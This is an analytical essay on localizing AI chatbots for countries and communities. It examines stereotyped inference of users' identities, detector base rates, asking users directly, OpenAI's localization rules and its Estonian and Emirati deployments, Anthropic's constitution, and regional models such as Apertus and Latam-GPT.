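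Adapting to a country can also mean adapting to its majority. Wedgwood and colleagues compared each answer from a model with the distribution of answers in a country. If the possible answers have an order, the median scores best because it has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. If they have no order, the most popular answer scores best. A model can therefore get the best possible score by always giving the median or most popular answer, regardless of how this affects minorities within the country. Instead of naming a country, a deployer could give the model the distribution itself, for example that most people in region C would consult their parents but about one in five wouldn't. The model then has a reason to leave room for both answers.

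Giving the model evidence instead of labels also helps reduce stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani describe methods that give the model examples of judgments by real members of a group, so that it relies less on associations with the group's name. They recommend checking whether an instruction brings answers closer to independent survey data, and whether the effect survives rewording. The test should include questions on which the groups hardly differ. If naming region C changes the model's answers to those questions, the model is overstating how much the groups differ.

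### Guessing who the user is

Models may infer a user's identity without being asked. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations between users and three open models. In one conversation, a man introduced himself and then talked about interests stereotypically associated with women, such as clothing design, and the model began to represent him internally as a woman. All three models sometimes inferred a gender that contradicted what the user had said. Adjusting the models' internal representations toward the stated identity largely corrected this.

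A model's answers also depend on the kind of clue it gets about a user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signaled American users' race or gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit statements. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, all written so that race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. For race, the changes in a model's answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of clue was the same. Between users of the same race with different types of clue, the correlation was only about 0.66. A system that seems to adapt to a community may therefore be reacting mainly to how people write.

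Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for a small community. Suppose 5% of users belong to a community that wants y, and a detector classifies 90% of members and 90% of nonmembers correctly. Among 1,000 users, it flags 45 of the 50 members but also 95 of the 950 others. The share of flagged users who belong to the community is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%$$

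If the model gives y to everyone the detector flags, it treats 100 people wrongly: 95 outsiders and the 5 members it missed. Giving everyone the default would be wrong for only the 50 members. The detector is still worthwhile if getting y helps each member more than about 2.1 times as much as it harms each outsider. That might be true of a warning about legal danger, but it is less plausible for family advice.

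The result depends heavily on the community's size. If the community made up 1.5% of users, only 12% of flagged users would belong to it. On a regional service where it made up 60% of users, the figure would be 93%. Guessing users' community therefore works best for a local majority and worst for small minorities, whom a shared default is also most likely to neglect. With a detector that is right 99% of the time, 84% of flagged users would belong to the 5% community. The calculation still assumes that all members want the same answer.

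### Asking the user

The alternative is to ask. The developer can also use the detector only to decide whom to ask. Suppose 80% of users answer such a question, all of them truthfully, that only members of the community want y, and that anyone who doesn't answer gets the default. For the same 1,000 users, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Members who get y | Outsiders who get y by mistake | Users asked |
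|---|---|---|---|
| Same default for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the detector | 45 | 95 | 0 |
| Ask everyone | 40 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask only those flagged | 36 | 0 | 140 |

Asking users gives the community's answer to slightly fewer members than acting on the detector does, but it doesn't impose that answer on anyone else. Asking only the 140 flagged users spares the other 860 an extra question, though some of the 140 might resent being asked if they realized why.

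The model should usually ask about the value judgment rather than the user's identity. "Do you want your parents' agreement before you decide, or would you rather weigh their wishes yourself?" is more useful than "Are you from region C?" A dissenter in region C can answer the first question honestly and get x, and nobody has to disclose their religion or ethnicity. The wording still needs care, because describing one option as mature and the other as obedient will push people toward the first.

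Questions take time, and some users won't know what they want until they have read some advice. For the job abroad, the model could start with z, then give advice closer to x or y once the user replies. It doesn't need to ask when the user's answer wouldn't change its response, such as when a user wants to know whether a vaccine causes infertility.

Current evaluation practices may discourage models from asking for missing context. Bao and colleagues argue that tests that score a single reply can mark such a request as evasive, even when it is the right response. They recommend that a model ask when the missing information would change what counts as a responsible answer, although their pilot didn't compare asking with guessing.

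A chatbot could save the user's answer as a setting and apply it to later conversations. The setting should override anything the system infers from a name, a dialect or an interest in clothing design. The user should be able to see, change and delete it. Deletion matters most where a relative or the police might read the phone, because a saved preference for x could reveal that the user is a dissenter.

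## What happens when a model is adapted to a country?

People can choose how a model treats them only if whoever runs the service lets them. When a ministry or a school system provides the service, the government makes many of the decisions a developer would otherwise make, such as which language the model replies in, which topics it avoids and what advice it gives by default. In the job-abroad example, region C's government could ask for a version that recommends y (seek your parents' agreement first). Region A's votes would then no longer determine the advice given in region C, but people in region C who prefer x (decide for yourself) would depend on their own government to leave x available.

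In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with data centers and a customized ChatGPT for their citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture." It presented the program as a way to spread democratic AI, which it defined as including the prevention of governments using AI to amass control. Adapting the model to local culture conflicts with preventing such control if a government regards loyalty to itself as part of that culture.

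### What OpenAI allows a country to change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) sets out the company's rules for local versions of its models. A few "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. It also won't allow anyone to use them for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

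OpenAI makes more specific promises about products that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

- Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts.
- If the law requires the model to leave something out, the response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it.
- The response will also identify anything that localization has added.
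- Users will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

These promises are clearer about facts than about values. OpenAI writes that a locally relevant model should reflect "cultural norms and values," but the only changes it explicitly allows are to language and tone. Whether to recommend x or y is a question of values. OpenAI could treat y as a local default that users can override, or decide that favoring y anywhere breaks its objectivity rule. On the stricter reading, every region would get z (both views), with local forms of address.

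Omissions can also change the balance of the facts. Suppose a country bans favorable statements about homosexuality. The model could still list the criminal penalties and describe religious leaders' objections, but it couldn't mention that medical bodies don't regard homosexuality as an illness. The answer would mislead even if every sentence in it were true. A notice would only partly correct this. OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a law banned safety-critical information, such as how gay men can avoid HIV.

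Notices about omitted content work best with filters, which block an identifiable answer. If a developer fine-tunes a model to emphasize a government's achievements, the model may never produce the criticism, so there would be no omission to disclose. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers this case. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI keeps that promise by asking ChatGPT the same political questions inside and outside the country and comparing the answers.

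OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity. Like its promises about facts and omissions, this one covers only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. An app that a ministry supplies to schools, or a model that officials use at work, may not count as such a product, so the people who use it may have only the red lines to protect them.

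### A chatbot for Estonian students

OpenAI names one pilot in its rules, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The pilot is part of AI Leap, a national program funded equally by the government and private companies. According to Apolitical's case study *AI Leap*, the pilot year included all 154 upper secondary schools in the country, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, often to get a finished answer quickly.

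The Estonian app is meant to make students work for the answer. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behavior, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and reassuring them that confusion is part of learning. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short.

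The criteria are a small written constitution for one subject, and they reflect a value judgment that a student's effort matters more than a quick result. Many students disagree. Riin Saadjärv, an education ministry official, told The Innovator, in *Estonia’s AI Leap*, that students at first "didn't like it at all" because they were used to quick answers. Schools have long overruled students on such matters, usually with good reason. Here the experts did so openly, and a student who wants a finished essay can still get one from another chatbot.

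Other changes are uncontroversial. Ivo Visak, head of the AI Leap foundation, told GovInsider in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that students treat chatbots like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal problems. A student in distress therefore needs the Estonian emergency number, 112, and local youth services instead of advice to call 911. Visak also sees a cultural reason to adapt the model. He told Plantera in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer* that the technology "is the face of its makers," including in how it talks about politics and values. The published descriptions of the criteria cover how the app teaches but don't explain how it should handle a political or religious dispute.

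The app replies in Estonian except in language lessons. Estonian has only about a million speakers, and they have good reason to want what Kymlicka calls an external protection against English.

Within Estonia, however, Estonian speakers are the majority, and more than a quarter of residents speak Russian as their first language. A Russian-speaking student stuck on a physics problem may understand the concept faster in Russian, but the app won't explain it in Russian, even though the underlying model easily could. The government is moving all schools to teaching in Estonian and argues, reasonably, that students who don't master the language will have fewer opportunities later. Even so, the rule that protects Estonians from a global majority can make learning harder for a minority inside Estonia.

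Whether that disadvantage is fair depends partly on whether anyone consulted the people it affects. GovInsider reports that the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI tailored the app, and that the Estonian Language Institute helps refine the models' language and cultural accuracy. Neither GovInsider nor Apolitical mentions a role for Russian-speaking students or their parents. Russian-speaking students may still have been among the about 900 students who tested the app before its national release, but testing a finished rule gives people less influence than helping to write it. As a compromise, the app could explain a difficult idea in Russian and then continue in Estonian.

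A recent Estonian law treats a student's conversations with AI as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. A student who is gay, or who has stopped believing in her family's religion, can therefore ask about it without her teacher finding out. The program's agreements with OpenAI and Google, which also provides a model, bar both companies from training on student data. However, researchers do use chat logs to study learning, and Visak acknowledges a debate about whether that is ethical.

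**How well it works.** By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. Plantera describes encouraging signs from the autumn 2025 trial in ten schools, where students said they enjoyed the app and trusted it more. Later reactions were less favorable, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean-language summary of OpenAI's November 2026 report on its education work. The 182 students who rated the app gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, and its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning far more students were unlikely to recommend it than were keen to. So few respondents may not be typical, and students may dislike a tool that is good for them. According to *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026), some students try to get around the app's restrictions and a few refuse to use AI at all.

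The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test whether the app improves learning. OpenAI's November report did not yet include results on learning. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has also carried out a risk analysis, which AI Leap calls independent and which is supposed to help the program support "the values of Estonian education." The centre may well have been frank, but its university helped to build the app. In its November report, OpenAI itself recommended that governments commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't refuse. Such an evaluation could test whether the app serves Russian speakers and other minorities as well as everyone else, which the learning trial isn't designed to do.

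### Two versions for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization rules, Semafor reported that the company was working with the Emirati AI conglomerate G42 on a very different adaptation, a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor that this version was for use by the UAE's government. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI agreed to that.

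OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE as well. It works much as it does elsewhere, but where Emirati law prohibits certain content, OpenAI plans to follow the law and tell users when a restriction applies.

| Version | Who adapts it | What is different | What users who disagree can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian learning app | Ministry, university researchers, OpenAI | Teaching style, language, local helplines | Use another chatbot |
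| Global ChatGPT in the UAE | OpenAI | Answers that the law restricts | See that something is missing and look elsewhere |
| Planned version for the UAE government | OpenAI and G42 | Dialect, possibly content limits and a political line | Not reported |

The global version fits OpenAI's rules fairly well, but the wording of its notices to users matters. Albergotti gives a hypothetical example: a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights is told that the request violates the law there. A gay teenager could easily take this to mean that asking was a crime. "Local law prevents me from answering part of this question" would be just as honest and less frightening. It would also better fit OpenAI's promise to explain why it had removed information.

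It is much less clear how OpenAI's rules apply to the version for the government. If only officials use it, OpenAI isn't providing it directly to consumers, so the promises about facts and notices may not apply. The red lines do apply, but whether a pro-monarchy bias would cross them depends on how the government uses the model. If a government press officer drafted a speech with it, nobody would expect the speech to be neutral. But if the government used the same model to answer residents' questions about its policies, the bias would reach people who had come for information. That could amount to the large-scale manipulation that OpenAI prohibits. The rules don't explain where OpenAI would draw the line or who would check.

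Officials could be misled too. If a civil servant asks for a summary of the arguments about a new labor law and the model leaves out the strongest criticism, she might unknowingly give her minister worse advice. A government that wants loyal public statements still needs accurate private briefings, so it has its own reason to want this version to flag omissions as well.

A pro-monarchy line would also be a poor guide to what people in the UAE think. Foreign nationals make up nearly nine in ten residents and have no vote. Citizens who disagree with the ruling families have few safe ways to say so. A model adapted to "the UAE" in this way would be adapted to its government. In Kymlicka's terms, adapting to the dialect is an external protection that is easy to defend, while a political line that residents couldn't switch off would be an internal restriction.

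OpenAI would have to enforce its red lines against a business partner. The chair of G42 is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti wrote that the UAE might be crucial as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought a further $50 billion. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, an announcement about data centers, OpenAI called the UAE its first partner in a program "rooted in democratic values." These ties are a good reason to have someone else check that OpenAI enforces its rules, though they don't show that it would bend them.

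### What has happened since

On November 2, 2026, Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, and OpenAI signed four agreements with organizations there. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the state news agency's account. One is with the national oil company and another with a state investor. A third, with a G42 subsidiary called Inception42, will promote OpenAI's models in government, business and education for five years.

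The fourth agreement concerns the government's own decisions. Abu Dhabi is translating some of its regulations into a form AI systems can read so that a model can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it and that officials make the final decision. The first pilot deals with food imports. Only this pilot exists so far, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026).

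Checking food imports involves few contested values, and a trader who is refused can at least find out which rule counted against her. Being able to trace a decision to a rule would matter even more if the government extended the system to, for example, permits for places of worship. But tracing only shows that a decision followed a rule. If a religious minority objected to the rule itself, a faster and better explained refusal would not resolve its complaint.

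The state news agency doesn't mention the specialized ChatGPT that Semafor described. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, an Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026) that the partnership with the government began early in 2026. The timing fits Semafor's report but doesn't prove that the two projects are the same. OpenAI and G42 may have finished the specialized version, dropped it or made it part of the five-year agreement.

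The five-year agreement could matter most for children, because it includes education. Estonia, the UAE, Jordan and Kazakhstan are among the first countries in OpenAI's *Edu for Countries*, a program for schools and universities. A government could copy Estonia's Socratic teaching style without copying its privacy law. If officials or teachers could read the conversations, students would have good reason not to ask about religion, sexuality or politics, even if the model was willing to answer. An education ministry might also want the app to teach the official version of the country's history. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's rules, a school app may not count as a consumer product, so OpenAI should state whether its promise about the balance of facts covers schools.

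### Anthropic's single standard

In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept. They also ask it to help people on their own terms and avoid making the world more uniform. They take this approach instead of providing for national versions.

The standard resembles group-aware consensus applied to one answer at a time, except that nobody votes. Claude has to predict what people in region C would object to, and language models can misjudge this badly, as when an Anthropic model greatly overstated how many Russians condemn sex outside marriage. "Reasonably" also leaves much to the model's judgment. Most people in a conservative country might reject any neutral account of homosexuality, and Claude would have to decide whether that objection is reasonable.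 Nobody in the country, including its government and its gay residents, takes part in that decision. This protects the residents from their government, but both depend on how Anthropic wrote the document and trained the model.

Anthropic's protections for users cover some deployments that OpenAI's promises about notices may not. A deployer can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's notices are more informative because they include the reason, but Anthropic's rule applies to any deployer that builds on a general-access Claude model, which could include a ministry. Anthropic's constitution doesn't necessarily apply to models that the company trains for specialized purposes, so a version made for one government could raise the same problem as the Emirati one.

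### Models built for a country or region

Some countries would rather build a model than negotiate over an American one. Estonia wanted a European chatbot for its schools, and its education ministry held talks with the French company Mistral. But Saadjärv said Mistral's product couldn't yet do what the ministry wanted.

In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model they trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. For controversial subjects, the developers had an AI model judge candidate answers against a written charter based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Because the charter is public, critics can dispute specific parts of it, but its emphasis on consensus is itself a bias. It would probably favor z on the job question and give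 little support to a community that wanted y. Training on Romansh text also helps the model write Romansh, but it doesn't give Romansh speakers any say over the charter. The Danish proposal for a constitution with minority wordings would go further by keeping a community's disagreement in the text.

AI Singapore's SEA-LION models cover Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Burmese. Several versions start from a foreign open model, such as Google's Gemma, and continue its training on regional text, so they may keep some of the values the original developer trained into it. The project's evaluation suite, SEA-HELM, tests cultural knowledge as well as language. For Filipino, it uses everyday situations that native speakers wrote, with answers they considered appropriate or inappropriate. This is better than translating an American test, but it makes the writers' judgments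 the standard. A Catholic in Manila may not know what a Muslim family in Mindanao considers appropriate, so a model could score well and still give that family poor advice. To detect this, evaluators would need to recruit writers from both communities and report the scores separately.

In February 2026, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence launched Latam-GPT, an open-source model that it hopes will counter the industry's American bias. SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes millions of pieces of data that the developers collected in Latin America. President Gabriel Boric said of the region, "We're at the table." But Brazil produces far more text than Paraguay, and city newspapers produce more than villages where people speak an Indigenous language. A model trained on everything available gives more weight to whoever publishes most, unless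 the developers correct for it.

The center is also working on a translator for Indigenous languages, according to *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America*, Lewis & Clark's profile of Freddy Vilches, who advises on both projects. A translator could let a Mapuche woman in southern Chile read the model's answers in her own language, but the answers might still reflect what most other Chileans think about land or family. For the model to reflect Mapuche judgments, Mapuche people would have to rate its answers or help write its principles.

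Latam-GPT also leaves many value judgments to whoever builds on it. WINK News reports that it is a tool for building applications, not a rival to ChatGPT. A bank, a ministry or an Indigenous organization could each fine-tune it toward different defaults. This helps minorities that have their own engineers and money, but most have neither and will use whatever application someone else builds. Chile's government isn't relying on Latam-GPT alone. In November 2026, it signed an agreement with OpenAI to support the use of AI in public administration and train civil servants.
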